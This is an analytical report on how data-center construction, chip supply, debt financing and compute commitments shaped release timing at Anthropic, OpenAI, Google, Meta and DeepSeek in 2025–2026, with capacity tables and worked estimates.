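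AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) gives the date of the Microsoft deal. The first date for Fluidstack, which leases data centers and runs them for AI developers, is uncertain because Anthropic shares the Lake Mariner site in New York State with G42, an Emirati AI company. Epoch AI counts 20,000 H100-equivalents there in October 2025, before Anthropic had announced its plans, and 72,000 at the end of March 2026. Some or all of the early capacity may have been G42's.

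### New Carlisle

Anthropic's largest site is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it, and Anthropic is its only listed user.

| Date | Working capacity (H100-equivalents) | Months since land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | – | 0 |
| Jun 2025 | 300,000 | 16 |
| Dec 2025 | 470,000 | 22 |
| Mar 2026 | 690,000 | 25 |
| Jun 2026 (projected) | 820,000 | 28 |
| Mar 2028 (projected) | 1,700,000 | 49 |

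The first phase was larger than the first two buildings at Abilene combined, and it opened six months before the second building. A 90-day training run on the whole phase, at 35% utilization and with 8-bit arithmetic, would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic therefore had enough chips for a very large training run by the summer of 2025, if it could use the whole phase for one job.

Anthropic also had a second Amazon site, the Madison campus, where Epoch AI dates the first 210,000 H100-equivalents to the day in June 2025 when New Carlisle opened. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using over a million Trainium2 chips. Epoch had counted 900,000 H100-equivalents at the two sites by then. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so that would be about 1.35 million Trainium2 chips, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure.

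Lead times measured from an announcement can be misleadingly short. Another Amazon site, in Ridgeland, had no working capacity in October 2025 and about 170,000 H100-equivalents by May 19, 2026. That was 29 days after the April agreement, but Amazon had been working on the site since at least the previous autumn.

### Which chips trained Claude

Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Its 2026 compute announcements don't link any named Claude model to a particular chip or site, so the dates for New Carlisle don't show how long it takes to go from construction to a model's release. OpenAI, by contrast, named a site for GPT-5.5.

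Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip makes it harder for outsiders to tell how investment in computing affects its release dates. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has built software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company says this took years and substantial investment. Anthropic can presumably move some jobs elsewhere when a site opens late, although a large pre-training run is much harder to move than user requests.

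### How lenders pay for the chips

Anthropic didn't have $35 billion to spend on TPUs when it planned the Fluidstack sites. It had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue at the time. Epoch AI traced how lenders supplied the money instead:

1. Anthropic committed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. A company created for this one transaction, AI XPV Platform, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks.
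3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, an average of roughly $2 billion each time. Epoch expected about $24 billion to have gone out by summer 2027.
4. AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, then uses Anthropic's payments to cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the racks. It then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

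Paying in stages keeps the debt from growing much larger than the value of the equipment that secures it. If a shipment of racks is late, the next payment is late too, and Anthropic goes without the chips during the delay.

Broadcom's backstop covers most of the debt but not all of it:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
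| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year once the lenders have paid out the full amount. Epoch treats this as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

The buildings have separate loans. Five project companies borrowed a total of about $15.2 billion:

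| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

The loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, which is most of the $12 billion that Epoch estimates land, buildings and utility works usually cost. Using several developers also saves time, because each already had land, permits and a power connection, and they can all build at once.

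TeraWulf builds the facilities at Lake Mariner and leases them to Fluidstack for an initial ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google agreed to protect the lenders if Fluidstack stops paying, in return for rights to TeraWulf shares. But this backstop takes effect only when each lease begins, so it doesn't cover construction delays. TeraWulf has promised to fund completion, but the lenders still charge 7.75% interest, which suggests they see some risk of delay.

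### Is money the limit?

Epoch concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its best evidence is that much of the lending came before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and that some lenders accepted $4.5 billion of exposure without Broadcom's protection.

Anthropic's later behavior supports the conclusion that in 2026 it was short of computing capacity rather than money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June. It raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Between those dates, it paid a premium for compute it could use immediately. A company short of money would have waited for the cheaper capacity it had already ordered.

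The conclusion is much less certain for other companies or for later years. Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold within months of the financing, so the loans now look prudent, but lenders couldn't have known revenue would grow that much. A startup that couldn't find a lender for a large cluster also wouldn't appear in Epoch's data, and a study of Anthropic alone can't show how many such startups there were.

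The backstops come from suppliers that profit when Anthropic uses TPUs, so a developer that bought other chips would need a different guarantor. Broadcom protects about 87% of the chip debt. Lenders to the B portion were willing to take Anthropic's risk directly, but they might not have lent the other $30 billion on the same terms. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to use the same structure to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, which would expose Broadcom or other guarantors to far larger potential losses.

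By November, Anthropic was warning investors that suppliers unable to get financing or credit support on good terms might deliver capacity late, raise its price, cut it or never deliver it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies this as a new risk in the company's revised public-offering filing. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depended on such conditions or gave someone a right to withdraw. One example is $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud provider Lambda, which ends if Lambda can't secure its lease.

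Elon Musk had written a week earlier that debt markets had almost closed to companies whose revenue depends on AI data centers. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies to rent out compute, so his remark is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic's warning is stronger evidence because the company had a strong incentive to reassure investors.

Only about 2% of the conditional commitments fall due before October 2027. If lenders pulled back now, Anthropic would therefore lose little capacity in the next few months, but the pullback would probably affect the models it trains from late 2027 onward.

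### Ordering before demand is known

Anthropic has to reserve compute years before it knows how much its customers will want. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for the compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described these risks at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it thought there was about a 90% chance that demand would be higher.

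That is very cautious by the usual standard. In a textbook model of the problem, a buyer should order enough to cover demand up to this percentile:

**cost of a missing unit ÷ (cost of a missing unit + cost of an unused unit)**

Ordering for the 10th percentile makes sense only if an unused unit of compute costs nine times as much as a missing one. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. On average, a missing dollar of compute therefore cost it about a dollar in lost profit, roughly the same as an unused one. With those costs, the formula gives an order at the median or slightly higher. But it leaves out the risk that a large enough surplus could bankrupt the company, whereas a shortage drives away some customers and annoys the rest.

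If Anthropic ordered for the 10th percentile, it should have expected to run short in most years. Such a plan would have fallen far behind demand in early 2026, when annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in five months.

Anthropic disclosed the size of its orders in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 for its public offering. Press reports on the original filing gave totals from $475 billion to about $800 billion, depending partly on whether they included leased chips. In the November 10 version, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. About half is due before the end of 2030, and the rest between then and 2045.

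Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The minimum is $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The payments start only as each company delivers the capacity. If a data center opens late, Anthropic doesn't have to pay for it until it opens, but it also has to wait for the chips.

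Anthropic's own capital expenditure makes up very little of its investment in computing infrastructure. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of signed leases that hadn't yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their usage or leave at short notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its obligations for the twelve months after September come to $70.7 billion.

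Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year if it stopped growing. That is slightly less than the year's obligations, which don't include salaries. Anthropic has enough cash for a bad year or two, and its revenue is still growing, but the quarterly increase fell from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. The company warned investors that it expects its growth rate to fall.

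Anthropic has two ways to reduce the risk. It offers businesses discounts if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. It has also started a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, buildings and power and Anthropic leases the chips. Anthropic secures the data center space early but puts off ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". It can leave the chips, the most expensive decision, until last because buildings and power usually take longer.

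Anthropic Direct should also reduce Anthropic's dependence on competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI products, and Anthropic warned in the filing that they might put their own needs first. But they are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models, which gives them some reason to keep supplying it.

### The shortage in early 2026

Demand grew much faster than Anthropic's spending on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high. More efficient models explain part of the gap, but Anthropic's supply of compute had still grown much less than the paid work it supported.

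Customers noticed the shortage mostly through usage limits. Anthropic cut quotas for Claude Code, its coding tool, at peak hours and encouraged people to work at quieter times. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes "aggressive rate caps" and a move toward charging by usage.

Service was also unreliable. In about March 2026 Alderson, who writes a technology blog, published 30-day figures from Anthropic's status page. The Claude website had been available 98.92% of the time and the API 99.26%, or nearly eight hours and just over five hours of disruption in a month. Alderson blamed the compute shortage, which is plausible, but software faults also cause outages, and the figures alone don't show the cause. The usage limits are better evidence of a shortage, because a company has little reason to limit paid use that it has the chips to handle.

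Anthropic couldn't solve its shortage of capacity simply by ordering more chips, because a new order would have joined a long queue. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that the chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more.

### Renting Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1. It expected access to more than 220,000 GPUs within the month because SpaceX had already built the data center. New Carlisle had taken 16 months from land clearing to reach a similar capacity.

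Anthropic used the new capacity for customers first. On the day of the announcement, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on most paid plans, stopped reducing individual subscribers' limits at peak hours and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Serving customers was probably also the best use of the site, because SpaceX had reportedly struggled to train Grok on Colossus 1's mixture of chips. Mixed chips matter much less for inference, where small groups of chips can each handle separate requests.

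Verdict reports that later in May Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, announced an extension of the deal to Colossus 2. SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison, gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion over three years, with lower fees in May and June while capacity was still arriving. By October, further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029.

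Capacity that is ready now costs more. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half its total compute expense, and told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Compute expense was 58% of revenue that quarter, up from 48% in the second. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue from one unnamed customer in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

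The supply could also end early. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the two agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX might do so if it needed the chips for its own models, and could in principle take back the first group by early April, just as the new TPU capacity is beginning to come online. Anthropic could also give notice once cheaper capacity arrives, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX agreements first.

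Renting Colossus 1 eased Anthropic's shortage quickly by moving existing chips from a developer with spare capacity to one with more customers than it could serve. Because this added no chips to the world's supply, not every developer could do the same at once.

### When a trained model is too expensive to serve

In its announcements, Anthropic has linked the shortage to usage limits rather than to any model's release date, and it cited hacking risks when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a clearer example of a shortage of inference chips delaying a finished model.

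OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, but only to developers and to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had run out of GPUs, and that it would add tens of thousands the following week and then open the model to the $20 plan. That rollout began on March 5. The shortage delayed access for most paying users by about a week, long after the training run had ended.

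The shortage had a longer effect on how OpenAI sold GPT-4.5. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the prices for GPT-4o. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep such a compute-intensive model in the API. In April it announced that it would replace GPT-4.5 with the cheaper GPT-4.1, and it withdrew GPT-4.5 in July, less than five months after the release. OpenAI had dealt with a similar shortage for GPT-4 by capping messages, but this shortage also affected who could use the model, what they paid and how long it stayed available.

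The number of chips a release needs depends on the model and how people use it. The model first processes the whole request, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips spend most of this stage moving data from memory. Long requests slow down both stages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many output tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from China. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

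| Length of request (input tokens) | Output tokens per second | Share needed for 10 million simultaneous users |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 6% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 70% |

The last column assumes that each user receives 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch considers acceptable. Ten million people asking short questions would hardly strain the supply. If the same people each ran a coding agent with a very long history to read, they would take up most of these chips. Growing use of agents can create a shortage even if the number of users doesn't change, and a developer that plans a release by counting subscribers may order far too little computing capacity.

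Epoch estimates worldwide demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Demand would reach the lower figure if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as Meta employees do, and the upper figure if each spent the most that some Apple engineers are allowed to, which is $300 a day. Because the Apple figure is a spending limit, the upper estimate is closer to a ceiling than a forecast.

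The growth rates matter more. With demand growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of about 2.9 each year. If demand started at 4 billion tokens per second and supply at 6 billion, the figure for medium-length requests, demand would catch up in:

**log(6 ÷ 4) ÷ log(2.9) ≈ 0.38 years**

That is less than five months. For short requests it would take about a year and a half, and for the longest requests demand would already be eight times the supply. At the low end of the demand range, supply would cover even the longest requests, though for less than a year.

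These dates are rough because the tenfold growth figure is based on total token counts at Google and across the industry, which combine small and large models. Epoch can't tell how much of the growth came from cheap models that need few chips. More efficient methods also let smaller models do work that used to need a large one, which lowers demand for the largest models but makes AI useful for more things.

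Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones. A developer could then release a small model to everyone on schedule and ration the large one until more inference chips arrive.

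## Google and Meta, which build for themselves

Google and Meta have each trained a flagship model and never released it: Gemini 3.5 Pro at Google and Llama 4 Behemoth at Meta. Both companies own data centers and pay for them largely with advertising revenue, so they could start building without relying on a cloud provider or borrowing as a startup would. Their data centers and money were not enough to get these models released. According to the best reports, the causes in both cases were the quality of the model and the way the company organized its work.

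### What ownership saves

Owning a data center doesn't seem to make it quicker to build. Owners wait for the same turbines, permits and grid connections as everyone else. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta took about twice as long or longer to go from land clearing to first operation as New Carlisle and Abilene, where Anthropic and OpenAI are customers. Epoch AI's records for Google's campus in Fort Wayne begin in September 2024, and in June 2026 Epoch didn't expect any chips to be running there until December.

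Google and Meta save the time it takes to agree on a contract, and they can change what an existing site is for. GlobeSt, a property news site, reports that Meta's Prometheus site began as a conventional data center in 2017 and that Meta switched it to AI in early 2025. The first AI capacity was working that autumn. A tenant would have had to negotiate that change with the landlord first.

Google still has to negotiate with a supplier and divide its chips internally. It depends on Broadcom for its TPUs, and City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes a long-term agreement between them on future generations of the chip. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported tensions between the cloud division and Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, over a constrained supply of TPUs. Unlike Anthropic, which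 can hold a supplier to a contract, DeepMind has to persuade its parent company to give it chips, and that company also earns money by renting TPUs to Anthropic.

Advertising revenue doesn't fully cover either company's spending. By July 2026, Google's free cash flow had turned negative, largely because of AI, and the company expected to spend $190 billion that year, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026). Meta brought in outside money for Hyperion, its largest site. In October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80% of a $27 billion venture that owns the site and rents it to Meta.

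### Google's chip schedule

Google has recently announced a new TPU generation about once a year, with Trillium in May 2024, Ironwood in April 2025 and the eighth generation in April 2026. Each takes more than a year to develop, so their development overlaps. Google took only 15 months to get the first TPU from design into data centers, but that chip could run models, not train them. In a 2019 paper, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that chip designers have to predict machine learning's needs two to five years ahead. The design of a chip that enters service in 2026 is therefore based on predictions from about 2024 or earlier. If a model runs late, Google can order more of an existing chip but can't quickly get a different one.

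The volume of chips can change much faster than the design. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total. That was roughly 800,000 chips, with an average of 2.5 H100-equivalents each, about the same as the GB200 chips in Abilene. Broadcom shipped 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, so the average chip must have been about 21% more powerful:

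**1.65 × 1.21 ≈ 2.0**

Most of the growth therefore came from volume, and the rest from newer designs. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that production shipments of the TPU 8i, the eighth-generation chip for inference, began in Broadcom's fiscal third quarter, which ended in early August.

Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* mentions growing shipments of Ironwood chips for Anthropic, so not all of these chips go to Gemini. Most of the third-quarter shipments probably came too late for Gemini 4's pre-training, because the chips still needed installing and the model was already in post-training by late September. They will matter more for serving Gemini 4 and training its successors.

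### One training run on many campuses

At the end of 2025, Google had more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, according to Epoch AI, mainly because of its TPUs. But Google's largest working campus in Epoch's June 2026 list, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 310,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third as many as Colossus 2. Google has spread its chips over many medium-sized campuses, several of them close together. The table adds up Epoch's estimates.

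| Campuses | H100-equivalents, Nov 2025 | H100-equivalents, mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs, Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln (Iowa and Nebraska) | 237,000 | 510,000 |
| New Albany, Columbus, Lancaster (Ohio) | 437,000 | 517,000 |
| Pryor (Oklahoma) | 18,000 | 310,000 |
| Six others | 246,000 | 485,000 |
| **Total** | **938,000** | **1,822,000** |

Google's real total is higher, because Epoch hasn't analyzed every site.

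Spreading chips across sites reduces the harm if one building is late, but it makes a large training run harder. The usual solution is to put a complete copy of the model at each site. Each copy processes different data, then the sites exchange and average their updates to the model before starting the next step. The constant traffic between chips that share a copy stays inside one building, where connections are fastest.

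Distance matters less than the capacity of the cables. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 60 miles through optical fiber, roughly the distance from Council Bluffs to Lincoln, while a training step on a large model can take several seconds. Sending the changes to the model's parameters takes longer. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the changes come to 2 terabytes, which would take 1.6 seconds to send on a link that carries 10 terabits per second. Google has its own fiber network and years of practice at training across data centers. According to its technical reports, it trained the first Gemini Ultra across several data centers, and Gemini 2.5 on groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in more than one data center. SpaceX reportedly struggled to link campuses that were much closer together.

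If Google gave the whole Ohio group to one 90-day run, at 35% utilization and with 8-bit arithmetic, the run could use about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is twice what the first two buildings at Abilene could do in the same time. Google could therefore have attempted a very large model without opening a giant site. Whether it did is unknown, since the model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives neither the generation nor the location of the TPUs Google trained it on.

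Google is now building larger campuses too. Epoch's June list includes Goodnight, which had its first 120,000 H100-equivalents that month and should reach 2 million in October 2027.

### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Nov 18, 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| Feb 19, 2026 | Google releases an update, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| May 19, 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.5 Flash and promises 3.5 Pro for June |
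| Jun to mid-Jul 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses both dates |
| Jul 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Sep 30, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon goes to selected organizations |
| Oct 13, 2026 | General release of Argon |
| Nov 10, 2026 | General release of Gemini 4 Carbon |

On May 19, Google described Gemini 3.5 Pro as already in internal use and expected to release it within weeks, so it had evidently done enough training to have a working model. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg, attributes the delay to Google's effort to bring the model's coding up to its competitors' level, the many groups with a say in the release, and rival factions each building their own coding tools. 凤凰网's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, adds that Google updated the training data in late June to improve the coding,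 with disappointing results.

Other reporters heard similar accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO*, counted three missed deadlines and interviewed three DeepMind engineers who blamed the company for not making coding a priority. Two of Cai's sources said Google delayed the flagship by two months after internal tests showed it was still behind in areas such as coding. These sources are anonymous and some may be the same people, but they agree on the main cause.

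The evidence on morale is weaker. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cites a July Axios report in which six current and former employees said poor morale at DeepMind had contributed to the delay. Some of them linked the low morale to Google's contract with the US military. Google denied that morale was holding back its models and said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Falling behind can also lower morale, and some of the employees described it that way.

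A shortage of chips could have caused the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, though none of these reports says that Google had a flagship it was happy with and no chips to serve it. Working capacity at the campuses in the table almost doubled between the release of Gemini 3 and mid-June, when Google had promised 3.5 Pro. But DeepMind shares that capacity with the cloud division and products such as Search, so it may well have had less than it wanted for repeating parts of the training. A shortage could also explain why Google kept releasing small Flash models, which need less computing power to serve the Gemini app's 900 million monthly users.

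On August 5, Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of the lab's daily work, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, became chairman. On September 23, Kavukcuoglu said that the next flagship was close, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Golberg (2026), in *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* ("Gemini 4 is arriving much earlier than expected"), reports that Kavukcuoglu described the model as in post-training and likely to come out well before the end of the year. But 凤凰网 had reported in August that Google had already postponed Gemini 4 twice, so whether the model is early depends on which plan it is compared with.

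The last steps before Argon's release were quick. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30, and Google gave it first to a small group of cybersecurity organizations while taking part in the US government's voluntary testing. Kavukcuoglu announced general access on October 13, and general access to a second model four weeks later (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu, 2026). If post-training was still going on when Kavukcuoglu spoke on September 23, Argon's release lag was at most 20 days. GPT-4's lag was more than six months, but that is counted from a different starting point, the end of pre-training.

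The new management can't take much credit for the pre-training, which must have been well advanced by August. Gemini 4 may also include some of the work on 3.5 Pro, but Google hasn't explained how the two are related. Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on some benchmarks. Bloomberg reported that some Google employees found Argon lacking in internal tests, but Google called the report inaccurate.

### Why Behemoth didn't appear

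Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. It previewed a larger model, Behemoth, on the same day and said it was still in training. Meta had already used Behemoth's output to help train Maverick, so Behemoth was useful inside the company even though Meta never released it to the public.

Meta published enough detail to estimate how much compute Behemoth needed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter in use and per token of data. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token, and Meta's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens:

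**6 × 2.88 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

Meta trained it on 32,000 GPUs, each achieving 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed the run would take about 48 days. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in October 2024 that Llama 4 models were training on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. Meta could apparently have repeated the run in a few weeks if it had known what to change. The run's total compute is also only about a tenth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which came out three months later, so Meta wasn't using its full capacity on this model.

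The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had first planned to release Behemoth in April, then in June, and had postponed it until autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve it, and staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor results in internal tests, and that the teams had stopped testing it after Meta set up a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

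The same month, SemiAnalysis suggested three technical causes: a shortcut in how the model processed long texts, a change partway through training in the method for selecting which parts of the model to use, and a switch to web data that Meta had collected itself and struggled to clean. It also thought that nobody had settled disputes between competing research directions. Meta hasn't confirmed this outside diagnosis. But all the suggested causes are research or management failures, and none of the three accounts mentions a lack of chips.

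### Prometheus and Muse Spark

Prometheus was not used to develop Llama 4, because its first AI capacity came into use about six months after Scout and Maverick were released. Epoch published the capacity figures below in June 2026.

| Date | Prometheus (H100-equivalents) | Meta's models |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 5, 2025 | – | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick |
| Oct 14, 2025 | 92,000 | |
| Jan 18, 2026 | 410,000 | |
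| Mar 12, 2026 | 490,000 | |
| Apr 8, 2026 | 490,000 | Muse Spark |
| May 18, 2026 | 680,000 | |
| Oct 1, 2026 | 1,000,000 (projected) | |

On these figures the site grew elevenfold in a year, but the real growth was slower because Epoch had counted some tents whose gas plant wasn't ready. Prometheus almost certainly missed the October projection. Meta still had chips at other sites during the delay. The same Epoch list gives about 170,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's site in Temple, Texas, from December 2025, and another 370,000 at Jeffersonville and Kuna from early June.

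Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new division, came out a year after Llama 4. Meta said that it had spent nine months rebuilding its methods, which matches the time since it created the division, and that the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Prometheus may have helped with the training, but the dates alone don't show it, and the rebuilding took up most of the year between the two releases.

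Muse Spark was also late. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta had postponed the model, then codenamed Avocado, from March to at least May because it performed worse than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta released it in April, before the revised date. By July, according to Bloomberg's sources, a recent Meta model had widened Meta's lead over Google in coding.

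### Hyperion's moving date

Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, and expected construction to continue until 2030. In 2025 Epoch gave late 2029 or 2030 as the completion date for the site, now called Hyperion. In its June 2026 list, Epoch projected no working capacity there on December 1, 2026, and 3.7 million H100-equivalents on January 1, 2028. The schedule appears to have moved up by about two years.

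Part of the difference may be that the dates refer to different things. The 2025 date was for finishing the project, while the 2026 figure is for capacity on a particular day, after which Meta could keep building. The project's scope has also grown, which by itself would normally delay completion. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said that Hyperion could expand to 5 gigawatts over several years, more than twice the size Meta had first described.

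Epoch's estimate changed, and it depends heavily on which chips Meta installs. 3.7 million H100-equivalents would need about 3 gigawatts of IT power with hardware as efficient as Abilene's, or 1.5 gigawatts with chips twice as efficient. An analyst who assumes newer chips can therefore project much more computing capacity from the same buildings.

It is less clear that Meta's construction has sped up. Going from zero to 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 13 months would mean adding about 285,000 a month, two to three times the pace at Colossus 2 between October 2025 and June 2026. Better chips make that easier, but it would still be a record. Epoch also gives January 1, 2028 as the date for three unrelated sites, so the date is probably approximate rather than a scheduled opening.

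When the first few buildings start working matters more for Meta's next models than either of these, as it does for OpenAI's at Abilene. Epoch's June list puts that between December 1, 2026, and January 1, 2028.

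## DeepSeek under restricted chip supply

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has more trouble getting chips than data center space. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough replacements. DeepSeek went 16 months between releasing V3 and V4, and outside reports attribute part of that gap to an attempt to train with Huawei chips. Yet the best open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by only about four months.

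### From V3 to V4.1 Flash

The compute estimates and scores below come from Epoch AI. The scores are on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Date | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 24, 2024 | V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 (March 2025 version) |
| Jan 20, 2025 | R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| May 28, 2025 | R1 update | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Aug 21, 2025 | V3.1 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
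| Dec 1, 2025 | V3.2 | – | 145 |
| Apr 24, 2026 | V4 preview (Pro and Flash) | – | – |
| About Jul 31, 2026 | V4-Flash update | – | – |
| By Oct 21, 2026 | V4.1 Flash | – | – |

DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. R1 and V3.1 used so little compute beyond V3's that they must have reused its pre-training. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), the July 2026 update to V4-Flash also kept the existing model and added post-training.

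### The reported failure on Huawei chips

In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Both accounts come from outside the company, and the length of the delay isn't known.

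DeepSeek's own statements at the V4 launch were about serving the model. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek said V4's throughput would be limited until the second half of 2026, when it expected more of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek also expected to cut V4-Pro's price as Huawei made more of these chips. The model already cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. Like OpenAI with GPT-4, DeepSeek released V4 before it had enough chips to serve it without limits.

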